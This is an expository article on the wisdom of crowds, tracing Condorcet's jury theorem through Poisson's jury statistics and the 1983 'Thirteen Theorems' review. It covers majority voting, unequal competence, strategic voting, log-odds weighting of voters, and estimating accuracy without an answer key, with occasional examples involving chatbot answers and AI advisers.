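# Wisdom of crowds: when combining many conflicting judgements beats a single one

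## Combining many judgements: the idea and its history

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that many fallible judgements, combined by a simple rule such as a vote or an average, can be more accurate than one judgement alone. Political theorists use it to argue for democracy, medical statisticians rely on it when they pool studies, and engineers use it to get reliable results from unreliable parts. The mathematics goes back to the eighteenth century. Combining judgements sometimes improves accuracy, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes reduces it, and most research on the subject has tried to identify the conditions that lead to each result.

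In every case, several sources give conflicting answers to one factual question, and somebody has to settle on a single answer. Nobody has an answer key, meaning the known correct answers to check the sources against.

Twelve jurors might hear the evidence about a burglary and split, with eight thinking the defendant did it and four thinking not, and none of them able to look up what happened. Nine clinical trials of the same drug against stroke might also give conflicting results, with six finding fewer strokes among the patients who took it and three finding no difference. A chatbot's answer to the same word problem can change from one run to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Out of twenty runs, thirteen might end in 56, five in 64 and two in 48.

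These invented cases all require combining several conflicting answers into one. They differ in how much the sources of those answers have in common. The jurors all heard the same witnesses, the trials may share a flaw in their method, and the twenty chatbot answers come from one model with the same training. A vote count doesn't show this, so thirteen votes out of twenty can be strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in another.

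### The basic terms

A *voter* is any source that gives an answer, such as a person, a study, a document or one output of a model. A voter's *competence*, written p, is its probability of correctly answering a given kind of question. A juror who would reach the right verdict in 70 out of 100 burglary trials has p = 0.7 for burglary trials.

How often a person is right depends on the kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of someone who is right more often than not over all guilty-or-innocent cases, and wrong more often than not over those in which the witnesses seem honest but lie. The wording of the question can also make people less likely to judge correctly. If a climate panel has to judge whether temperatures will rise by 2.3 degrees, and the true figure is 2.3, most members may well vote no, because the evidence fits 2.2 and 2.4 about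 as well as 2.3.

*Independence* means that knowing whether one voter is right gives you no information about whether another is right. If two independent jurors each have a competence of 0.7, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the second juror instead copies the first, both are right with probability 0.7 and both are wrong with probability 0.3. Each juror is as competent as before, but they are both wrong more than three times as often. A secret ballot stops one voter from influencing another, but it does not guarantee independence, because even voters who never meet can make the same mistake if they saw the same misleading evidence.

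An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many answers into one. *Majority vote* picks the answer given by more than half of the voters. Theorists usually assume an odd number of voters to avoid ties. With more than two possible answers, there may be no majority, and the most frequent answer is then called the *plurality*.

### Two options or a number

The mathematics of combining judgements differs between questions with two possible answers and questions whose answer is a number. With two options, all the wrong votes go to the same one, so the result depends on whether voters are right more than half the time.

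A numerical estimate can be wrong by a little or a lot, and in either direction. Say a tower is 101 metres high and three surveyors estimate 98, 103 and 105. No two of them agree, so a majority vote is useless. The average is 102, which is off by one metre, while the surveyors were off by three, two and four, because errors on opposite sides partly cancelled. If all three had used the same stretched tape, it would have lowered every estimate, and averaging would not have removed that part of the error. For numbers, the condition that judges are right more than half the time is therefore replaced by the condition that their estimates centre on the truth. The famous example of combining numerical estimates is Francis Galton's 1907 report on a crowd guessing the weight of an ox.

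The chatbot's word problem is effectively a choice among options, even though its answers are numbers. The average of the twenty answers is 57.2, which no run gave and which is almost certainly wrong. Averaging makes sense only when an answer that is close to correct is still useful.

### Condorcet and Poisson

The mathematical study of voting as a way to find the truth starts with the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who published his *Essai* on the probability of majority decisions in 1785. Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, describe its purpose as giving members of a society enough assurance that the decisions of juries and electorates are correct. Condorcet took the correct choice in an election to be the candidate or law that would best serve the common good, and treated each vote as an honest but fallible opinion about which one that was.

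The main theme of Condorcet's book is now called the jury theorem: if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a larger group has a better chance of a correct majority. Condorcet also asked how high that chance should be. His answer was "moral certainty", a risk of error so small that people disregard risks of that size in daily life. He calculated it from life tables, and *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019) gives the figure as 1 in 144,768.

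Condorcet knew that real voters are unequal and talk to each other, though later critics often treat his theorem as if he had forgotten this. In *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Urken complains that scholars constantly cite Condorcet's book but seldom read it, and lists the topics of its fourth part: voters with different chances of being right, voters who influence one another, and voters who act in bad faith. Condorcet also discussed the practice of counting the votes of relatives as a single vote, an early attempt to deal with opinions that are not really separate.

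Condorcet had little data, but Siméon-Denis Poisson had the French government's statistics on criminal trials, which covered about 7,000 defendants a year. He used them in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837). From 1825 to 1830 juries of twelve could convict by seven votes to five. They convicted 61% of defendants, and this rate changed by only about a percentage point from year to year. The share of defendants convicted by exactly seven to five was also steady, at 7%.

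Poisson used two observed rates to estimate a juror's competence and the probability, before the trial, that a defendant was guilty. For all crimes together he got a competence of very nearly 3/4 and a prior probability of guilt of 0.64. These values fit both rates. If twelve independent jurors are each right with probability 3/4, at least seven vote to convict a guilty defendant 94.6% of the time and an innocent one 1.4% of the time. The overall conviction rate is then 0.64 × 0.946 + 0.36 × 0.014, or 0.61. The same calculation for exactly seven votes to convict gives 0.07. He estimated a higher competence for crimes against property (about 13/17, or 0.76) than for crimes against the person (a little over 2/3).

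From these two numbers he could calculate how far to trust a narrow verdict. A juror with competence 3/4 is three times as likely to be right as wrong, so each vote for guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 3 and each vote against divides them by 3. A seven-to-five vote for guilt has a net two votes, so it multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 = 9. The odds before the trial were 0.64 to 0.36, or about 1.8 to 1, and the verdict raises them to about 16 to 1. The chance that the conviction is a mistake is therefore 1 in 17, or about 0.06, which is Poisson's figure. If the starting odds had been even, it would have been 1 in 10. Pierre-Simon Laplace had earlier put the chance of a mistake at nearly 2/7. He gave no weight to the fact that a defendant had already been arrested and committed for trial, and he assumed that a juror's competence was equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1. Poisson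 objected that this made a seven-to-five verdict equally reliable whichever twelve people gave it.

Poisson saw that the method had a second solution. The same two rates also fit jurors who are right only a quarter of the time, judging defendants of whom only 36% are guilty, and no one can tell from the votes alone which solution is correct. He chose the first for ordinary courts because he considered it unreasonable to suppose that they generally judge contrary to common sense, but he thought the second was right for the tribunals of the French Revolution.

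The weaker assumption is that jurors vote independently. Jurors argue in one room before voting, but Poisson never discussed whether their votes depend on each other, as his translator Oscar Sheynin notes. His own figures suggest that they do. He calculated that twelve French jurors would all vote to convict in only about one trial in fifty, and would all vote to acquit about half as often. English juries had to be unanimous, and he concluded that such a rule could work only if some jurors gave up their opinions. Antoine Augustin Cournot, another French mathematician, tried to model the dependence in 1838 and 1843. Henri Poincaré later dismissed the whole enterprise, arguing that people follow each other like sheep.

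### Neglect and rediscovery

After Poisson, the subject received little attention for more than a century. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Concorcet, Marquis de*, mathematicians considered Condorcet a mediocre mathematician until about 1950. A few people worked on related problems. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) wrote three pamphlets on voting in the 1870s, apparently without knowing of his French predecessors. When the Scottish economist Duncan Black checked Dodgson's college library in the late 1940s, he found that nobody had ever cut the pages of the volume containing the key French papers.

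Black revived interest in Condorcet's work with *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), but the jury theorem did not persuade him. He rejected the idea that an election has a correct result apart from what the voters want. The philosopher John Rawls later doubted that votes could be independent enough for the theorem to apply. In 1965, Brian Barry was perhaps the first political theorist of the twentieth century to think that it mattered for democracy. Poisson's work on juries was not revived until 1973, when the statisticians Alan Gelfand and Herbert Solomon took it up.

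Meanwhile, engineers had reached some of the same results by a different route. In 1956 Edward Moore and Claude Shannon published a study of how to build reliable circuits from less reliable relays, which is the jury problem with relays in place of jurors.

### The 1983 review and its assumptions

By the early 1980s there were many results, but they were scattered. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) collected them in the eighteen pages of *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, drawing on political science, psychology, statistics and engineering. They examined how a group's chance of a correct judgement depends on its members' competence, the rule that combines their votes and the group's size. Much of the material was not in print, and the credit lines for seven of the thirteen theorems include the word "unpublished". They omitted proofs for lack of space. They also remarked that the results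 could be applied to artificial intelligence or the theory of automata by relabelling the variables. Versions of their last theorem had already appeared in books on pattern recognition and early neural networks.

The paper deals only with choices between two options. The authors thought this less of a restriction than it looks, since many procedures for choosing among several options break down into a series of two-way votes. But such a series can go badly wrong, for a reason that Condorcet himself had found. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option enters the contest last will win.

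The first three theorems rest on five assumptions, and the later parts of the paper relax all but one of them.

| Assumption | Meaning | Where the paper relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | One voter's being right is no clue to another's | One theorem, on groups that partly follow an opinion leader |
| Equal competence | Every voter has the same p | Seven theorems on mixed groups, and the one on weighted votes |
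| Simple majority | More than half the votes decide, and all votes count the same | The theorem on real juries, and the one on weighted votes |
| Two alternatives, one correct | Every vote is either right or wrong | Nowhere |
| Even prior odds | Before the vote, each alternative is equally likely to be correct | The theorem on real juries, which follows Poisson |

Unequal competence gets most of the attention. Only one theorem deals with the assumption of independence, which Poincaré and Rawls had attacked, and it covers only the case of one leader whom everyone is equally likely to follow.

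All five assumptions presuppose that a correct answer exists. Grofman and colleagues describe it as a "true" ordering of the alternatives by some standard, such as justice or the public interest, against which one can judge the group's choice. The standard has to be independent of the vote, so that a majority can be mistaken. A diagnosis or a sum in arithmetic easily meets this condition. Verdicts are less simple. Poisson thought that no calculation could establish whether a defendant had committed the crime, so he redefined a correct conviction as one that the evidence was strong enough to justify. Elections are harder still. Some philosophers doubt that there are facts about what is politically right, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, it is often unclear whether voters are supposed to judge who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy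 the citizens' preferences. Those two questions can have different answers. The nine drug trials could have the same problem. If the drug works in younger patients but not in older ones, trials with different patients may give conflicting results without any of them being wrong.

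## Majority voting among independent voters

Condorcet's jury theorem covers the simplest case, in which all five assumptions hold. Anyone who knows the voters' competence can then calculate exactly how often the majority will be right.

Take three voters with a competence of 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three may be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number N of voters, with m = (N + 1)/2 the smallest majority, the formula is

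P(N) = sum over h from m to N of C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h)

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. The table gives some values.

| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 13 voters | 51 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.229 | 0.074 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.644 | 0.764 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.771 | 0.926 |
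| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

Majority accuracy can rise quickly with the number of voters. Grofman and colleagues give the example of 13 voters who are each right 80% of the time, and whose majority is right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy rises much more slowly when voters are barely better than chance. If each is right 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 voters for the majority to be right 98% of the time.

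### Why two more voters help

Suppose three voters with competence 0.7 have voted and two more with the same competence join them. Adding voters in pairs keeps the number odd. The new voters can change the result only if the vote was two to one and both of them side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority 9.3% of the time, because exactly one of the first three is right with probability 0.189 and both new voters are right with probability 0.49. They overturn a correct majority 4.0% of the time, because exactly two of the first three are right with probability 0.441 and both new voters are wrong with probability 0.09. The majority's accuracy therefore rises by 5.3 percentage points, from 0.784 to 0.837.

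The same argument works for any odd N, and the gain from two more voters is

(2p − 1) × C(N, (N + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((N + 1)/2)

Only the factor 2p − 1 can be negative, which happens when p is below one half. Every extra pair of voters then makes the majority less likely to be correct, so the best group is a single voter. With a competence of 0.3, a majority of three voters is correct 21.6% of the time, and a majority of thirteen only 6.2% of the time. Anyone who knew that p was 0.3 could choose the opposite of the majority's answer and be right as often as a majority of voters with a competence of 0.7. But the votes alone don't reveal whether p is 0.3 or 0.7, which is the problem Poisson ran into with his two solutions. When p is exactly one half, extra voters make no difference.

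A single extra voter doesn't help either, if the group settles ties by tossing a coin. Fourteen voters are exactly as accurate as thirteen.

If each voter independently has a probability p above one half of being right, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near p, so the majority is almost certainly right. The entry rejects this conclusion for real electorates because their members share the same limited evidence and so are not independent.

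A larger jury also convicts fewer innocent defendants and acquits fewer guilty ones. If each juror is right with probability 0.7 whether or not the defendant is guilty, a jury of five deciding by majority convicts 16% of the innocent and acquits 16% of the guilty. With eleven jurors, both figures fall to 8%. For a fixed body of evidence, one can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, but here each new juror adds an independent opinion. Grofman and colleagues call it "quite startling" that twelve jurors make fewer errors of both kinds than six.

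### Numbers against skill

The table also suggests that a large group of weak voters can match a small group of strong ones. Grofman worked out the exchange rate in 1978 and called the result the Dummkopf-Witkopf theorem. If N voters have competence p, and a rival group has competence p − x, the rival group needs y extra members, where

y = N × 0.25x(2p − 1 − x) / [p(1 − p)(p − x − 0.5)²]

For eleven voters at 0.7 against a group at 0.6, x is 0.1. The numerator is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0075 and the denominator is 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.0021. That makes y = 11 × 3.57, or about 39 extra voters, so it takes about 50 voters at 0.6 to match eleven at 0.7. The approximation is good. An exact count gives the eleven a 0.922 chance of a correct majority, and the weaker group reaches the same figure with 49 members.

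Two groups of independent voters are about equally accurate when N(p − 0.5)²/[p(1 − p)] is the same for both, where N is the number of voters and p is each voter's probability of being right. Because the distance of p above 0.5 is squared, halving it means roughly quadrupling the number of voters needed for the same accuracy. Matching 11 voters at 0.7 takes about 50 voters at 0.6, about 207 at 0.55 and more than 5,000 at 0.51. The weaker voters must still be better than chance, since no number of voters at 0.5 can match one voter at 0.6.

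### What the size of the majority reveals

So far the calculations have given the majority's accuracy before anyone votes. Once the votes are in, there is more to go on. Poisson's calculation for a seven-to-five verdict works for any vote. Votes on opposite sides cancel, so if the odds were even beforehand, k votes for an option and N − k against it make the odds that it is correct

[p/(1 − p)]^(2k − N)

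The exponent is the margin, the number of votes by which one side leads. Among equally competent voters, only the margin matters, so an 8–6 vote is exactly as reliable as a vote of 2–0 or 101–99.

In practice, the last comparison would usually be wrong. Two hundred voters with a competence of 0.7 would split about 140 to 60, and almost never 101 to 99. Anyone who saw such a close vote should conclude that the voters are less competent than supposed, or not independent. The rule is correct only if p is known and the vote doesn't cast doubt on that value.

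*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the rule to a person who asks several AI systems the same question. With fourteen independent advisers, each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before the votes are known. If they split 8–6, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.845. A 10–4 split would raise it to 0.994. It is therefore reasonable to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one, even when all the advisers are good.

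They mainly study how often such a person will see the advisers disagree. They count a panel as visibly split if there are at least two votes on each side, since one dissenting vote could be a single adviser's slip. With twenty advisers at p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is visibly split on about 61% of questions. This is because all twenty advisers are right on only 12% of questions, and exactly nineteen are right on 27%.

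Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a split more likely. Both probabilities approach 1, but the probability of a correct majority does so faster only when p is above 4/5. Avoiding a split requires nearly all the advisers to be right, and the chance of that shrinks by a factor of about p with each adviser added. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks by a factor of about 2√(p(1 − p)), because wrong majorities in large groups are mostly near-ties. Any particular near-tied arrangement of K votes has a probability of about [p(1 − p)]^(K/2), and there are roughly 2^K such arrangements.

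At p = 0.7, the two factors are 0.7 for near-agreement and 0.92 for error. The probability of near-agreement therefore falls much faster than the probability of error, and in a large enough panel a split becomes more likely than a correct majority. At p = 0.9, the factors are 0.9 and 0.6, and a correct majority is always more likely than a split. The factors are equal when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives p = 4/5. Below that value, Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a split first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with 6 advisers at p = 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75.

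A split and a correct majority usually occur together. With fourteen advisers who are each right with probability 0.7, 89% of panels are both divided and right. Adding advisers beyond the crossover still improves accuracy, so the crossover isn't a signal to stop. The result shows that disagreement alone is no evidence that voting has failed. The paper leaves for experiments the hypothesis that people lose trust in a panel when they see it split.

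The paper also warns that average accuracy on a mix of easy and hard questions is a poor guide to how well voting will work. Suppose fourteen advisers score 0.7 on average because half the questions are easy, with p = 0.89, and half are hard, with p = 0.51. The majority is almost always right on the easy questions but right only 53% of the time on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.76, far below the 0.94 that Condorcet's formula gives for p = 0.7.

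### Voters of unequal competence

Real voters also differ in competence. This matters little when their competences are spread symmetrically around the average, because results like Condorcet's then hold with the average in place of p, as Feld and Grofman proved. Three voters at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 reach a correct majority with probability 0.788, against 0.784 for three voters at 0.7.

When voters differ widely in accuracy, the majority can do better than chance even if the average voter does worse, and the reverse can also happen. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three voters whose probabilities of being right are 0.72, 0.72 and 0. The average is 0.48, but the majority is right whenever the first two voters are both right, which has probability 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518. In the opposite case, (1, 0.28, 0.28), the average is 0.52. The first voter is always right and needs support from only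 one of the others, but both of them are wrong with probability 0.72 × 0.72, so the majority is right only 48.2% of the time.

A bare majority is enough to win, so competence beyond it is wasted. The group (0.72, 0.72, 0) wastes none, because its two good voters are exactly the two it needs. In (1, 0.28, 0.28), the perfect voter still has only one vote and needs a weak voter to be right too. A manager who could divide a total competence of 2.1 among three voters would do better to give two of them 1 and the third 0.1 than to give each 0.7, because the two perfect voters would always form a correct majority.

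If three voters have an average competence below 0.471, their majority cannot be right more than half the time. When the average is low, the majority is most accurate if two voters have all the competence, each with 1.5 times the average. Both are then right with probability (1.5 × average)², which is above 0.5 only if the average is above √2/3, or 0.471. By symmetry, an average above 0.529 guarantees a majority that is better than chance. Between these values, the result depends on how competence is distributed among the voters. The range narrows as groups grow, to 0.476–0.524 for five voters and about 0.498–0.502 for 101.

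In a large group, the majority's accuracy depends almost entirely on the voters' average competence. Grofman and colleagues stated without proof that, as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 if the average is above one half and 0 if it is below, however unequal the voters are. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved this in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* by finding the worst way to distribute a fixed total of competence. When the average is above one half and the group is large enough, the majority is least accurate if all voters are equally competent. Condorcet's theorem already shows that accuracy approaches 1 for equal voters, so it must also do so for unequal voters with the same average.

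If voters' average probability of being right is exactly one half, the outcome remains uncertain however large the group. In a group of 2m − 1 voters, the majority does best when m − 1 voters are always wrong and the other m are each right with probability 1 − 1/(2m). The majority is then right only if all m are, which has probability (1 − 1/(2m))^m. That is 0.5625 for a group of three, 0.579 for a group of five, and e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, in the limit. The worst distribution reverses each voter's chances of being right and wrong, which gives about 0.39 in the limit. Owen and colleagues remark that a large group of people who are on average "half-wits" can therefore have a probability of being right anywhere between 0.39 and 0.61.

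The limit theorem requires voters' average competence to stay above one half by some fixed margin as the group grows. If newcomers' competence falls towards one half fast enough, the majority's accuracy can fall to one half too, according to the Stanford entry. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each enlargement of the group improves accuracy.

Sometimes enlargement does help even though it lowers the average, and one can calculate when. Suppose two newcomers with competence a join an odd-numbered group whose members all have competence p. Comparing the wrong majorities they correct with the right ones they overturn, as before, shows that they improve the group only if

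[a/(1 − a)]² > p/(1 − p)

Adding two voters to a group makes its majority more likely to be correct if their competence is above a threshold, which depends on the competence of the existing members but not on the size of the group. The threshold is 0.604 for a group at 0.7, 0.667 for a group at 0.8, and 0.75 for a group at 0.9. Three voters at 0.9 have a correct majority 97.2% of the time, and adding two voters at 0.7 lowers this to 96.3%. This loss comes from giving everyone an equal vote, and weighting votes by competence avoids it.

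This matters for arguments about democracy, because it seems to favour rule by a competent few. The Stanford entry describes two replies. One is that electorates aren't formed by admitting the most competent citizens first. If a larger group is a larger random sample of the same population, its average competence doesn't fall, so the larger group keeps its advantage. The other is that nobody knows who the competent citizens are. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are better judges, but argues that no one can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by those chosen.

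Unequal competence also affects what one can learn from the size of a majority. If every voter has a competence above one half, a larger majority is more likely to be right than a smaller one, but a single bad voter can break this pattern. In a group with competences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, a majority of exactly two is right two times in three, while a unanimous vote is certainly wrong because the third voter always is. Grofman and colleagues think the normal pattern, with larger majorities more reliable, is a reason for small assemblies to require more than a simple majority. They cite some evidence from American state legislatures that smaller chambers do so more often. The drawback of such a rule is that it leaves the closest questions undecided.

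### The majority against its best member

A majority can beat its average member more easily than its best one. If three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their average is 70% and their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so they would do better to let the first voter decide. This example does not show how often that happens in groups that were not hand-picked.

An old result by the psychologists Steiner and Rajaratnam gives the expected competence of a group's best member. If N people are drawn at random from a population with normally distributed competence, the i-th best will on average stand at the percentile 100(N + 1 − i)/(N + 1). The best of three stands at the 75th percentile, the best of four at the 80th and the best of nine at the 90th. (Grofman and colleagues give the 75th percentile for a group of four and the 80th for a group of five, but by their own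 formula each group is one person too large.) Each new member raises the best member's expected percentile by less than the one before.

Grofman's 1978 calculations compare the majority with the group's best member, assuming that members' competence has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/N. In these calculations, the majority is the better judge for groups of up to 35 when average competence is below 0.55. When the average is between 0.55 and 0.59, this holds for groups of up to 21, and between 0.59 and 0.77 only for groups of up to about 11.

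These ranges appear to be reversed. For 35 people with an average competence of 0.52, the assumed standard deviation is √(0.52 × 0.48/35) = 0.084. The best of the 35 stands at about the 97th percentile, so that person's competence is about 0.68. The majority is right only 59% of the time, so the best member does much better, although the published rule favours the majority.

The pattern is the same at an average competence of 0.7. In a group of five, the best member has a competence of about 0.90 and the majority an accuracy of 0.84. In a group of nine, both are at about 0.90. In a group of 21, the best member is at about 0.87 and the majority at 0.97. The ranges therefore make sense as the group sizes up to which the best member is more accurate than the majority. The lower the average competence, the larger the group must be for the majority to overtake the best member. Grofman and colleagues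 add that the results "need some qualifications".

In most real groups, comparing a majority vote with the best member's judgement has limited practical use, because a group can follow its best member only if it knows who that is, whereas it can take a majority vote without knowing.

### Voters who do not vote as they believe

Besides the five assumptions, all these results assume that voters vote for the option they think is correct. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this can fail even when everyone wants the right verdict. In their model, honest voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by voting differently if the others didn't change their votes.

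A vote makes a difference only when the other votes are evenly split, which on a jury of nine means four against four. A juror who wants the correct verdict should therefore vote for whichever verdict is more likely to be correct, assuming the others have split 4–4. In Condorcet's own setting, this is still the verdict the juror already favored, because the other eight votes cancel out.

Lopsided evidence can give a juror reason to vote against their own clue. Suppose each of nine jurors gets a private clue that points to guilt for 90% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones. Every juror is then better than chance in both cases, being right 90% of the time when the defendant is guilty and 60% of the time when the defendant is innocent. A clue pointing to guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and a clue pointing to innocence divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the odds were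 even to begin with, a juror with a guilty clue will think the defendant is probably guilty. But under majority voting, that juror's vote decides the verdict only if the other eight split 4–4. If those eight voted according to their clues, their clues together make innocence about 50 times as likely as guilt. Adding the juror's own clue reduces this to about 22 to 1, so the juror should vote to acquit.

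If all nine reason this way, they acquit everybody and their votes carry no information. That outcome isn't stable either, because the argument assumed that the other eight were voting honestly and fails when they aren't.

Changing the voting rule can make honest voting rational again. In this example, the jury could require seven votes out of nine to convict. A juror's vote then matters only when exactly six of the other eight vote guilty. In that case, the odds are 8 to 1 for guilt if the juror's own clue points to guilt, and 5 to 3 for innocence if it points to innocence, so each juror does best by voting honestly.

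Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring juries to be unanimous, which most people regard as a protection for the innocent, makes verdicts worse. Suppose six jurors each have a clue that is right with probability 0.7, and the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. A juror whose clue points to innocence can affect the verdict only if the other five all vote to convict. If those five followed their clues, the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the juror should also vote to convict. In equilibrium, jurors with an innocent clue vote to convict about 65% of the time, and the jury convicts 19% of innocent defendants and 52% of guilty ones. If conviction requires only four of the six votes, following one's clue is an equilibrium, and the jury convicts 7% of the innocent and 74% of the guilty.

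In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the prediction in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people, each with some private information, made a decision like a jury's under either majority rule or unanimity, and some groups could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own information, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. A model in which people sometimes make mistakes could explain both findings. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit can block a conviction.

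People do sometimes vote strategically, at least in small groups with a strict rule, but the damage can be smaller than the theory suggests. Strategic voting may also be less common outside the laboratory. According to the Stanford entry, many voters may be unable or unwilling to reason in this way, jurors who talk beforehand have less cause to, and people care about voting sincerely for its own sake. In a large group, even a weak preference for sincerity can outweigh the incentive to vote strategically, because the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small. For voters with a competence of 0.7, that chance is about 14% in a group of nine and about 1 in 77,000 in a group of 101.

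## Weighting voters by reliability, and estimating reliability without an answer key

Adding two voters with accuracy 0.7 to three with accuracy 0.9 made the group less accurate because every vote counted equally. Poisson's reasoning about jury verdicts leads to the best unequal weights for independent voters.

### The log-odds weight

As in Poisson's calculation, a vote by an independent voter with competence p multiplies the odds of the chosen option by p/(1 − p). If the odds between A and B were even at the start, the votes give

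odds for A = (product of p/(1 − p) over A's voters) / (product of p/(1 − p) over B's voters)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log odds for A = (sum of w over A's voters) − (sum of w over B's voters), where w = log(p/(1 − p))

So A is more likely to be correct than B exactly when its voters have the larger total weight. No rule can do better than always picking the more probable option, so this weighted vote is the best possible rule for independent voters. In natural logarithms, the log-odds weight w is 0.41 for a voter who is right with probability 0.6, 0.85 for 0.7, 1.39 for 0.8 and 2.20 for 0.9. A voter who is right half the time has zero weight. Below one half the weight is negative, so the vote counts as evidence for the other option. If one option was more likely beforehand, the logarithm of its prior odds is added to its total weight.

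This result is the last of the thirteen theorems in the 1983 review. Grofman and colleagues credit it to an unpublished 1979 proof by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and note that William Pierce's 1961 dissertation on reliable digital systems already contained it. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), with cases in mind such as a company whose heads of production, marketing and personnel have to agree on a decision.

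Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, work through a group of five voters whose probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best member is right 90% of the time, but a simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, because the three weak voters can outvote the two strong ones. Log-odds weights give each strong voter 2.20 and each weak voter 0.41, so two strong voters who agree outweigh everyone else by 4.39 to 1.22. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the weak voters decides. Both strong voters are right with probability 0.81, they disagree with probability 0.18, and a majority of the weak voters is right with probability 0.648, so the weighted vote is right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

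Rough estimates of competence are often good enough, because the weights don't have to be exact. In this group, any weights that make a strong voter count for more than one and a half weak ones lead to the same decisions, and log-odds weights make a strong voter count for 5.4.

A small change in one voter's competence can change the best voting rule when the group is near the point where the rule switches. In a group with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The 0.70 voter outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to let that voter decide alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.70 against 0.673 for a simple majority. If the 0.55 voter improves to 0.65, that voter's weight rises to 0.62. Any two voters now outweigh the third, so the best rule is a simple majority, with an accuracy of 0.719. The switch happens when the improving voter's competence reaches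 about 0.61. The other two weights don't change, because a voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence.

More generally, with an odd number of voters, a simple majority is the best rule if even the weakest possible majority outweighs the remaining voters. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers this question and the cases where the best rule is a simple majority among only the most competent members.

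Grofman and colleagues remark, from work then in progress, that the best weights don't improve much on a simple majority, especially in large groups. If the group of five grows to twenty-five, with ten voters at 0.9 and fifteen at 0.6, the simple majority is right 99.4% of the time and the weighted vote 99.95%. The gain shrinks from five percentage points to about half a point. But weighting now prevents more than 90% of the majority's errors, up from about 40% in the group of five. Whether the remark holds depends on how serious a rare mistake is.

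### Estimating competence from agreement

These calculations assume we know each voter's competence. Sometimes we can estimate it from a track record, as in Shapley and Grofman's examples of standardized exams and forecasts of whether gold will rise the next day. Otherwise voters could rate each other, or state their own confidence, which a later section covers. But if the same independent voters answer many questions, their answers alone can be enough to estimate their competence.

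Scott Feld found the simplest version, which the 1983 review calls "Correcting a True-False Exam Without an Answer Key". Suppose a student answers correctly with probability p, and the majority of the rest of the class is independently right with probability M. On a true-false question, the student and the majority agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the student's rate of agreement is

r = pM + (1 − p)(1 − M)

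Subtracting one half and rearranging gives

r − 0.5 = (2M − 1)(p − 0.5)

A student's rate of agreement with the majority, minus 0.5, is therefore proportional to the student's competence minus 0.5. (The 1983 paper mistakenly prints the last 0.5 as 0.05.) If the majority is right 90% of the time, a student with competence 0.8 agrees with it on 74% of questions, and a student with competence 0.6 agrees on 58%. These rates exceed 50% by 24 and 8 points, the same three-to-one ratio as the 30 and 10 points by which the students' competences exceed 50%.

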